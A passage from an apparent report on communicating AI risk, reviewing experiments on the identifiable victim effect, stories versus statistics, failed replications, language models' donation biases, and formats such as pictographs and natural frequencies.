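A harm scenario can change what people do about a risk without changing their estimate of it. In the experiments on imagination, participants estimated how likely an event was. Other research, mostly on charity, measures how much people give and whether they give more when they know who is suffering. The *identifiable victim effect* is the reported tendency to care or give more for one specific victim than for victims described by a statistic. For instance, a regulator who has met the 71-year-old woman with the blood thinner might spend more on preventing dosing errors than one who has seen only the injury rate, even if both accept the same rate. Recent evidence suggests that the effect is small at best, although psychologists long treated it as well established.

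### The first experiments

In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people feel "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe" when a known individual dies, but little of this about deaths that are only statistics. The usual illustration is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) points out that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

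Jessica's case can't show that identification caused the generosity, because she was also very young, in immediate danger and in the news. In 1997, Jenni and Loewenstein tested four explanations for why people respond more to identified victims: they are more vivid; they are certain to suffer, while statistical victims are only likely to; the harm to them has already happened, which makes it easier to assign blame; and an identified victim is a group of one, so rescuing her solves the whole problem. They found strong support only for the last explanation. A disease that kills all 100 members of a small group seems much more disturbing than one that kills 100 people across a whole country.

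Small and Loewenstein doubted that this was the full explanation. To test identification by itself, they had to identify a victim without revealing anything about her, since even a name might win sympathy. They therefore varied only whether somebody had already picked the victim. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and half of them lost the tokens in a draw. Each student who had kept the tokens could share them with one who had lost theirs. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. They could learn nothing about their partner from the number, and nobody ever found out who their partner was. Yet those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 among those who drew it afterwards.

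The second experiment took place in airports, shopping centers and other public places around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four needy families. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and in the other it was about to choose. Donors never learned which family it was. They gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

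### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether identifying victims also increases donations when the victims are a group. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a new drug. The drug would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in either case. The students said how much they would give.

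| What students knew about each child | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only the illness | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

(Average hypothetical donation, in shekels.)

Identifying details affected how much students offered only when there was a single child, and only the version with a photograph differed reliably from the version without any identifying details. When they saw photographs, students offered nearly twice as much for one child as for a group of eight that included the same child.

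A second experiment, with 112 students, produced the same pattern and measured students' emotions to help explain it. Students who had seen a photograph of a single child rated their distress at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.0 among students who knew nothing about the child. The two groups' ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly differed. In a third experiment, 78 students could give away real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. They gave 6.37 shekels on average for one child and 3.22 for eight. But all the children in this experiment had names and photographs, so the difference shows the effect of the number of victims, not of identification.

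*Compassion fade* is the tendency to help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that people both intended to help larger groups less and actually helped them less. The decline was more closely related to how good people expected to feel about helping, and how much difference they thought they could make, than to concern for the victims. If the same holds for AI, a forecast of 10,000 injuries might move readers less than a forecast of one, partly because they doubt they can make a difference.

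### Teaching people about the effect

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments in this field. They tested whether people who learned that specific victims provoke stronger reactions than statistics would correct for this tendency, and in which direction. At a university in Pennsylvania, 121 people earned $5 each for a survey and then read a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and included her picture. The other gave statistics, such as the number of people in Ethiopia who needed food. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining the tendency, with Jessica McClure as the example.

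Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 on average for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson made their giving consistent, but only by reducing what they gave to Rokia, and Small and colleagues concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness".

The lesson may have sounded like criticism of people who give to identified victims. To check, the researchers gave it to 99 more people, telling half that people react more to individuals and the other half that people react less to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference.

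In a third experiment, with 159 people, one group both read about Rokia and saw the statistics. They gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 from those who read only about Rokia and $1.14 from those who saw only the statistics. Of the experiments, this one most resembles a risk report that presents a case with a rate. If the result carried over to such reports, adding the rate would make readers less willing to act on the case without making them care more about the total.

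Small and colleagues argue that feelings drive the response to a specific child and that calculation weakens those feelings, whereas statistics evoke little feeling to weaken. In an experiment that supports this explanation, 165 people either did arithmetic or wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby" before they read the letter. Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who wrote about their feelings, but the task made no difference to donations from people who read the statistics. Because everyone did one of the two tasks, the experiment can't show whether calculating lowered donations to Rokia or thinking about feelings raised them. The first experiment also gives the theory only weak support, because people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

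### Failed replications

These were small experiments, and later work has been much less encouraging. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, summarises a 2016 meta-analysis in which Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments. They found a modest effect for single victims, with a correlation of 0.10 between identifying the victim and helping, and a negligible effect for groups. Across all the results, the correlation was 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

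In 2024, Maier and colleagues published a preregistered replication of the Rokia experiment with a much larger sample. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in the same replication atlas that covers the letter task, lists it as a failed replication. After allowing for the lesson, the kind of victim explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment and 0.0% in the replication, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.3%.

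That upper limit corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.11, so the replication rules out an effect close to the size of the original but can't quite rule out one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

Maier and colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's collection and, after allowing for publication bias, estimated an average effect of almost exactly zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their statistical method can pull estimates toward zero twice, first through its assumptions about how large a real effect would be, and again when it averages the result with the possibility that there is no effect. This objection is a reason not to rely on the reanalysis, but it doesn't apply to the new experiment.

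Kogut and Ritov's second experiment also failed to replicate. In a preregistered repetition, also published in 2024, 2,003 Americans read online about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs. The analysis kept 1,835 of them. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a detectable difference to donations or distress. People offered about $3 out of an imaginary $5 whichever version they read. The repetition therefore found no preference for one child over eight, but people still offered no more to save eight lives than to save one.

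### Whether imaginary money hides the effect

Both replications used hypothetical donations, which a defender of the effect could blame for the results. People give up no money in a hypothetical donation, and if many of them offer most of an imaginary $5 to anyone in need, they have little room to offer more to a named child. In Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, the effect was distinguishable from zero when people gave real money but not when they only said what they would give, although the difference between the two kinds of study could easily have been due to chance.

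However, Kogut and Ritov's first two experiments also used imaginary money and found the effect. The objection also doesn't account for a large experiment that used real money. For *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) sent letters to 25,797 previous donors to a charity. The letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than the letter about a statistical victim.

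Regular donors may give out of habit, whatever the letter contains, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Repeating the Rokia experiment with real money and a few thousand strangers would be a better test. For now, though, it would be unwise to assume that a named victim greatly changes what people are willing to do.

### Stories about AI with and without a victim

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested the effect using stories about AI risks. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post by members of the research team, the team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people), harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The team recruited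 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, who each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and afterwards. Concern rose after either version, but more after the one about an individual victim.

The difference was 0.06 points on the concern scale, with a p value of 0.016. The post doesn't give the length of the scale or a standardised effect size. If about half the participants read each version, the p value and sample size imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.11, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier concern. That is about the size of Lee and Feeley's average effect. Most of the increase in concern seems to have come from reading about an AI risk at all, in either version.

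*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* also contradicts itself about which stories were more vivid. The text says that people rated the stories with individual victims as more vivid and that this explained their greater concern, but a figure caption describes those stories as "LESS vivid". The caption also codes individual victims as 0 and statistical victims as 1, while the text codes them as 1 and 2. Under either coding, a negative number means that the statistical version scored lower. The reported effect of victim type on concern through vividness is negative (−0.04), as expected if the statistical stories were less vivid and vividness raised concern. The caption could be right only if vividness lowered concern, so it is almost certainly a mistake. A team member confirms in the comments that the data and code are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so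 readers can check.

The experiment measured concern and not probability. Someone who reads about a person poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI system designed may become more worried without thinking such an attack any more likely. Nor can the result show whether readers' concern moved closer to what the evidence warrants. One commenter made much the same point, arguing that concern is a poor target unless people also come to understand something true, and the team member conceded that the outcome measure was imprecise. (Researchers have compared stories and statistics as persuasive messages in many other fields.)

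### Language models as donors

People increasingly ask language models to help assess risks, so it matters whether the models also favor identified victims. Raiyan ran ten experiments on 16 models in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers. In the first experiment, based on the one about Rokia, a model decided how much of an imaginary $5 to give. Across 3,726 trials, the models gave an average of $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical victims, an effect size of d = 0.22.

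Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect for single victims. But Lee and Feeley's figure of 0.10 is a correlation, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.20. When compared as Cohen's d, the effects in models and people are nearly the same size.

The models also varied widely around the average. Eight of the 16 gave significantly more to the identified victim, two gave significantly more to the statistical victims, and the other six showed no clear preference.

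| Model | Effect (d) | Favored |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.56 | Identified victim |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.55 | Identified victim |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | Identified victim |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | Identified victim |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.30 | Neither clearly |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.43 | Statistical victims |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.85 | Statistical victims |

(A selection from the 16 models.)

Raiyan concludes that models specialised for reasoning reverse the effect. The evidence for this is thin, since DeepSeek-R1 is the only one of the 16 models that Raiyan classifies as a reasoning model. The study provides somewhat better evidence that training a model to follow instructions strengthens the effect. The instruction-trained version of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B had a d of 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the version without that training. But this is only one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways.

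In an experiment with 8,238 trials, asking the models to reason step by step made the bias worse, increasing the effect from 0.15 to 0.41. Nearly all of the change came from larger gifts to the identified victim. Raiyan suspects that each emotional sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, but has not yet checked this against the models' written reasoning. The effect disappeared when the models were told to think about lives saved per dollar. An assessor who uses "think step by step" to make a model impartial may therefore make it more biased, at least with models like these.

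Explaining the effect to the models slightly reduced their gifts to the statistical victims and left gifts to the identified victim unchanged. In Small and colleagues' experiment with people, the explanation instead reduced gifts to Rokia, the identified victim, although Raiyan presents the two results as closely matching. The models also showed no special preference for single victims. With full details, one victim and a group of eight received almost identical amounts ($3.60 and $3.59).

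Some of these answers may reflect the models' exposure to the research. Rokia appears in a famous paper that is probably in their training data, and when Raiyan asked directly, the models could nearly always define the identifiable victim effect. A model that recognises the experiment might imitate the published result or avoid it. For models, as for people, dividing up $5 is also a different task from estimating a probability. Anyone who uses a model to score risks, or to stand in for an expert in a risk model, can test for the effect more directly by submitting the same scenario with and without a named victim and comparing the scores.

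### Whether favoring an identified person is a mistake

Psychologists usually call the effect a bias, which assumes that people ought to treat the two kinds of victim alike. Philosophers disagree about whether they should. Suppose a health ministry can pay either for an operation that will save the woman with the blood thinner from certain death, or for a repair to the chatbot that will prevent five deaths next year among a million patients. The two cost the same, and nobody knows who the five would be.

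The case for the repair is that every life has equal value, so five lives count for more than one. The five are as real as the woman, and next year they will have names and families too. Small and colleagues call equal valuation "straightforwardly normative" from a utilitarian perspective, but add that there is no correct amount to give to someone in need. The experiments can therefore show only that people are inconsistent, not that they give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else.

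One reply is that the woman's risk is far more concentrated. She faces near-certain death, while each patient faces a risk of five in a million. If people with the most to lose have the strongest claim to help, hers is much stronger than any patient's. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, covers the debate over whether concentration matters in this way.

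A related reply starts from what the ministry could justify to each person. According to contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people's objections count one at a time instead of being added up. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a version that judges each objection by the person's prospects before the outcome is known. If the ministry pays for the operation, each patient misses a five-in-a-million reduction in risk, but if it pays for the repair, the woman loses her life. Her objection is stronger than any of theirs, so on this view the ministry should save her.

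This view is also attractive outside rescue cases because it explains why a government may vaccinate a whole population against a dangerous disease even though the vaccine will kill one person in a million. The program improves everyone's prospects, so the government can justify it to each person, including anyone the vaccine kills.

But this argument seems to depend too much on the ministry's ignorance. Suppose a sealed envelope in its office contains the names of the five. While the envelope stays shut, on this argument, each patient has only a tiny complaint and the woman should get the operation. Once an official opens it, the ministry knows which five people face death, and on most views it should now help them, even though nobody's danger has changed. A contractualist could reply that the real risk to each person matters, not what the ministry knows. But then, in many cases where deaths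 look statistical, the risk may really be concentrated on particular people, and the argument for favoring the woman would often fail.

The answer also depends on when the ministry offers its justification. Before anyone fell ill, the woman was one of the million patients. Each had about one chance in a million of needing the operation and five in a million of needing the repair, so all of them would have chosen the repair. A contractualist can insist that the ministry owes her a justification now, when she is dying. But a ministry that always reasons like this will follow a policy that everyone would have rejected at the start.

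Both replies also have trouble with disasters. A five-in-a-million chance that all the patients die together gives each of them the same risk as five scattered deaths. If only individual risks count, the ministry has no more reason to prevent the disaster than to prevent the scattered deaths, and it should save the woman before doing either. Many people would find that hard to accept, particularly if the disaster could kill everyone alive. A defender can let large numbers outweigh a stronger individual claim, but then has to explain why five deaths don't outweigh it.

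Even if these replies succeed, they don't justify the preference for Rokia. The letter with statistics mentioned more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately, not people with a tiny chance of going hungry some day. Many of them may have been in as much danger as Rokia, but the letter didn't name them. Similarly, if a report on a chatbot names one of fifty injured users, she has no stronger claim to help than the other 49. All fifty, though, might have a stronger claim than future users who each face a very small risk.

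Small and colleagues offer a more practical defense of appeals that feature a single victim. Money spent on one famous child could do more good elsewhere, but people might give less overall without these appeals, so charities that use them may still do more good in total. This defense holds only if a named victim raises substantially more money, and in Lesner and Rasmussen's experiment the letter about one victim did not.

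## Experiments comparing stories with statistics as messages

Donations measure only one effect of a message. A report about a chatbot could also change how reliable readers think the chatbot is, whether they approve of it, or whether they plan to keep using it. Researchers in communication, medicine and economics test for such effects by giving some people a story and others statistics, usually in support of the same claim.

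*The narrative bias revisited* cites a classic 1977 study in which Borgida and Nisbett found that a few brief personal accounts influenced students' choice of courses far more than average course ratings did. Psychologists call this a bias because the students gave a handful of opinions more weight than a much larger sample. Later experiments have often found the opposite, and the reviews that combine them seem to contradict each other.

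### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 15 studies and found statistics slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of 0.10 between the type of evidence and persuasion. If we randomly picked one person who had read statistics and one who had read a story, the reader of statistics would be more persuaded about 56% of the time.

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions, such as a plan to get vaccinated. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that the result depends on how emotionally involved people are. Stories were more influential when the threat was severe, when the issue concerned health, or when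 it affected the readers themselves, and statistics were more influential otherwise.

A single average for "persuasion" hides these differences. If statistics do better on beliefs and stories do better on intentions, a review's overall result will depend on how many of its studies measured each. The mix of mild and severe threats also affects the result. Xu (2023) covered 65 comparisons with 13,113 people and found an overall correlation of 0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero. Stories did have an advantage in health messages that recommended preventive behavior. Both explanations predict this, since such messages concern the reader's own health and are meant to change the reader's intentions.

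Zebregs and colleagues suggest that statistics are better at changing beliefs and attitudes because all three mainly involve thinking, while stories are better at changing intentions because both have more to do with feeling. In the chatbot example, "1 in 200 answers about doses is wrong" measures how reliable the chatbot is. The story of the woman with the blood thinner doesn't give that rate, but it shows a patient what could happen if she trusts the next answer. For severe threats, *How anxiety leads to suboptimal decisions under risky choice situations* (Yang, Saini and Freling, 2015) attributes people's overuse of anecdotes to anxiety.

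The two explanations sometimes lead to different predictions. If researchers ask people how likely they are to catch a deadly illness, Zebregs and colleagues' result suggests that statistics would be more persuasive, because the question is about a belief, but Freling and colleagues' result suggests that a story would be, because the threat is severe and personal. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that stories about the environment increased both people's intentions and their perception of risk. This seems to fit Freling and colleagues' result better, although questions about perceived risk may measure worry as well as probability. Studies of severe health threats may also ask about intentions more often. A meta-analysis can't easily separate the two explanations, because topics and questions weren't randomly assigned to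 the studies.

If Freling and colleagues are right, stories should have a large advantage over statistics when the subject is an AI catastrophe, because it would be severe and would affect the reader. There are also no past cases to count, so the statistics on this subject are at their weakest.

The choice between a story and a statistic usually matters less than whether people get a message at all. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that agree with it and 0.19 with such attitudes. Both are larger than the average differences between stories and statistics. Similarly, in Tabi Ward's experiment on AI risks, most of the rise in concern occurred whichever version people received. None of these averages shows whether people ended up closer to the truth, because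 a persuasive message can be wrong.

### What people remember the next day

Most readers of a safety report don't act on it immediately. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how the effects of stories and statistics change after a day. In their main experiment, 985 people considered three imaginary products and guessed the probability that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. They knew that any share of positive reviews was equally likely, so a sensible starting guess was 50%.

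For one product, they then read a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they read a story made up of one random review and six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a diner called Justin complains about stale fish and a rude waiter. They learned nothing more about the third product. Everyone guessed immediately and again a day later, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $30.

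| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief straight away | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Change in belief a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| People who remembered the kind of information and whether it was favorable | 27% | 61% |

(Changes are in percentage points from 50%, in the direction of the evidence. The figures come from a 2022 draft by Graeber and colleagues.)

The effect of the statistics on people's guesses faded by 73% in a day, while the effect of the stories faded by only 32%. People's first guesses were quite reasonable. If we treat each story as a single review and ignore its details, a correct calculation would have moved their guesses by 22.0 points for the statistics and 18.7 for the stories. People therefore didn't overreact to the stories when they read them, and one review came to outweigh a larger sample only because they forgot the sample sooner.

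Graeber and colleagues think this happens because similar memories interfere with each other. People can easily confuse "4 of 13" with a figure for another product, but Justin's stale fish is much harder to confuse with anything else. Consistent with this explanation, the gap grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. There was almost no gap among people who remembered what kind of information they had read and whether it was favorable.

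In another experiment, the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic. This didn't change their first guesses, but the statistic had more influence the next day. A safety report might likewise make its failure rate more memorable by describing a typical failure, though the cases that reach the newspapers are seldom typical.

*The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994) reports the opposite pattern. Statistics still influenced beliefs after 48 hours, and vivid statistics did so after a week, but stories had no detectable effect at either point. Each participant read only one message and so had little to confuse it with. This may explain why the statistics lasted, but it doesn't explain why the stories faded.

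Graeber and colleagues also excluded anyone who admitted to writing the information down, so their result probably applies better to a minister who heard a briefing last week than to an assessor who can look up the failure rate again.

### Stories that turn out to be irrelevant

If the newspaper then discovers that the woman had used a different company's chatbot, readers should return to whatever they thought of the first chatbot before the story appeared. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tested a similar situation with 1,500 people and imaginary companies. Participants saw one analyst's opinion of a company, either as a verdict alone or with a paragraph of reasons. In the most important cases, they then learned that the analyst had been talking about another company, so the correct estimate was again 50%.

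People's estimates were still 1.3 points away from 50% on average after a bare verdict, and 4.2 points away after a story. Stories had an effect even when people knew beforehand that the information was irrelevant (3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for bare verdicts). When the researchers replaced the glowing or damning paragraphs with more neutral ones, they no longer detected a difference between stories and verdicts.

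Four points is a small error, but the texts were short, bland and about fictional companies. People were also more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict, although the estimates were worse. If the same is true of AI incidents, correcting a dramatic account will do less to repair the impression it left than correcting a dry report.

### Headlines about an AI catastrophe

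*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests some critics' claim that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does. The three preregistered experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, on one of three topics: catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none.

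The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. They thought present harms more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

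For the question about capability, respondents rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who learned that a catastrophe is possible could give a higher rating without thinking it more probable. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their clearest result still comes from the ambiguous question.

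The experiments also don't address part of the critics' argument. Headlines about extinction might still take up lawmakers' time even if they don't make anyone less worried about biased software, because people can rate every risk as high but a legislature has to choose which bills to debate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change after a talk at Harvard by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Among 89 people who answered before and after, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50% to 70%, although the mean rose by only six percentage points. The respondents had chosen to attend, about half of the audience didn't complete both surveys, and there was no control group, so the survey is poor evidence of how such a talk would affect other people.

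### Stories about the reader's own future

A scenario may affect readers more when it happens to them. Two recent experiments used AI to help write such stories, though about risks other than AI. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system that asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects them, and suggests the next few words as they continue it. The first experiment had 1,007 participants, and its story began with a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. The second had 894 participants, and its story began with a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

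| Topic | Compared with | Closeness | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

(Increases are in standard deviations. Closeness is how close the risk feels to the person's own life.)

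Writing about their own lives made both risks feel closer to participants by nearly the same amount, but it clearly increased support only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. In the first experiment, people who knew little about science funding changed their minds more than people who knew the subject well. But the researchers replaced their two attitude questions with seven better ones for the second experiment, so some of the contrast may come from that change.

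Both experiments compared different kinds of story, and no participants read plain statistics. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) compared stories with a factual report. In that study, 1,654 American parents read about two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read about both in a policy document. Others read letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, whose name and age they had supplied.

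Parents who read the letters felt more empathy with people in 2050 than parents who read the report, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Their support for a package of climate policies was almost the same (0.01 and 0.05 points lower on a seven-point scale). Each parent could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did so was three or four percentage points higher among the letter readers, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

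The letters also made the good future seem less likely. The stranger's letter lowered its perceived likelihood by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and the child's lowered it by 0.30. Neither letter clearly changed how likely the bad future seemed. The finding was exploratory, but it adds to the evidence from the experiment on the hard-to-imagine illness that describing an event vividly doesn't always make it seem more probable.

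The analysis left out parents who hadn't opened both scenarios, leaving 659 people who read the report but only 515 and 480 who read the letters. The researchers had planned this exclusion, but it is a weakness because the remaining letter readers may have been unusually patient or interested. This would probably have made the letters look more effective than they were, so it is unlikely to be why the letters failed to increase support.

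### The campaigners' case for present harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand regulation of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they advise campaigners to talk about present, concrete harms instead of extinction. They argue that governments give more attention to problems that voters consider important, and that voters rank AI well below war, climate change or unemployment. Years of prominent warnings about extinction don't seem to have changed that ranking. They attribute this to people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with events unlike anything in their own lives.

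The team also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the more extreme risks. This may be the weakest step in the argument, because voters worried about their jobs could be satisfied with a law about jobs.

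Hoes and Gilardi's results partly support the campaigners, since people take present harms more seriously. But headlines about catastrophe also raised concern about it, so people don't simply dismiss such warnings. People who report concern in a survey may not act on it, for example by writing to a politician.

These experiments concern mobilisation, not accuracy. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend using the availability heuristic. Their example is Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide followed long conversations with a chatbot. They note that his case leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be, and they recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". This may be good advice for a campaign, but a risk assessor who followed it would give readers a worse idea of how often the harm occurs. A campaigner could reply that the public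 gives AI too little attention, and that better priorities would justify a mistaken belief about frequency. To judge that reply, we would need an independent estimate of how much attention each risk deserves.

### Formats that weaken a story's pull

An assessor who wants readers to remember a case without overestimating the risk could choose examples whose mix of outcomes matches the base rate. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) tested this idea in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*. Participants imagined having angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease, and chose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure. They all read accounts by imaginary patients and learned the cure rates, including 75% for bypass surgery. When the cure rates appeared in ordinary prose, about 40% of participants chose bypass surgery if the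 mix of successes and failures in the accounts matched the rates, compared with 20% if it didn't.

This method is impractical for rare harms. To represent the chatbot's error rate, a report would need 199 accounts of correct doses for every account of a wrong one. The report could still choose its harmful cases in proportion to the injuries each type of failure causes. Under the hypothetical injury rates for the chatbot, a report with seven cases should have four about missed strokes, two about wrong doses and one about dangerous combinations of drugs. Readers would learn roughly which failures do the most harm, but they would still need a number to know how common the harm is.

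Another option is a *pictograph* or icon array, a grid of small figures in which color shows how many people an outcome affects. When Fagerlin and colleagues presented the cure rates this way, whether the patients' accounts matched those rates no longer clearly affected people's choices. In a second study, 40% of people who saw a pictograph chose bypass surgery, compared with 27% of those who didn't. A quiz about the trade-offs between the treatments had no such effect (27% with the quiz and 28% without). These percentages measure the accounts' influence, not how many people chose correctly, since a patient may have good reasons to avoid major surgery.

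Pictographs might reduce the influence of a story, or they might only make the statistics more convincing. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, separated these possibilities in an experiment with 1,539 people. Everyone read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of patients. Half also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches had continued. Her case added no information, because she was already counted among the 12.7% of patients whom the injections had not helped. Half of each group saw an icon array, in which a circled figure represented Jamie for those who had read about her.

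Jamie's story made people think the injections were less effective, and the icon array made people think the injections were more effective. The array offset roughly two thirds of the story's effect, but the story lowered people's opinion by about the same amount whether or not they saw the array. In an earlier experiment, Line and colleagues added a patient whose treatment succeeded, but this didn't reliably cancel the effect of the failure either. A company that answers every story of an injured user with one about a satisfied user may therefore achieve little, and it also gives the impression that the two outcomes are equally likely.

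Pictographs may also help people understand numbers a little. In one of the trials in *Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information*, people who saw a pictograph averaged 4.25 on a comprehension test, compared with 3.71 for those who read only text. The difference was no longer significant by the researchers' standard after adjustment for age, education and health literacy. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient leaflets, warns that some readers have trouble with graphs and that studies disagree about whether graphs make people overestimate small probabilities. That matters for AI, where many of the probabilities are small. A grid of 100 figures also can't show anything rarer than 1%, and showing a 1 in 100 million chance would take 100 million figures, too many to fit on a page.

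*Natural frequencies* are counts that follow one group of people or events through each step, instead of giving a separate percentage for each step. Suppose the company adds a monitor to its chatbot. The monitor flags 90% of wrong doses but also 2% of correct ones, and a newspaper tells the story of a patient whose life the monitor saved. Many readers would conclude that a flagged answer is almost certainly wrong.

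In natural frequencies, the chatbot answers a million questions about doses each week, and 5,000 of the answers are wrong. The monitor flags 4,500 of these, along with 19,900 of the 995,000 correct answers. So fewer than one in five of the 24,400 flagged answers are wrong. The percentages contain the same information once we know that 0.5% of answers are wrong, but few readers will combine them correctly.

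The case for natural frequencies rests on this kind of reasoning and on experiments like those with Linda, in which counts reduced the conjunction fallacy. This is weaker evidence about stories than the pictograph studies provide, because none of those experiments tested counts against a vivid case. Natural frequencies were also unpopular in *Patients Prefer Pictures to Numbers*, which describes interviews with 100 patients about ways to present a drug's benefit. Of the 68 who preferred one format, 57% chose a picture and 9% chose natural frequencies. But an assessor can draw the counts, for example as a block of 24,400 flagged answers with the 4,500 wrong ones in a different color. According to the guide for leaflet designers, diagrams that show one group inside another can improve people's answers to problems of this type.

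## What scenario planning and forecasting studies show

The experiments on stories and statistics mostly gave people a short text and a few minutes. Scenario planning and forecasting tournaments are closer to the work of an AI risk assessor. Scenario planners give managers several stories about the future and a day or more to work through them, and tournament researchers check thousands of predictions against what happened. Scenarios change experts' minds quite often, but it is much less clear that they improve experts' judgment.

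### What scenario planners claim

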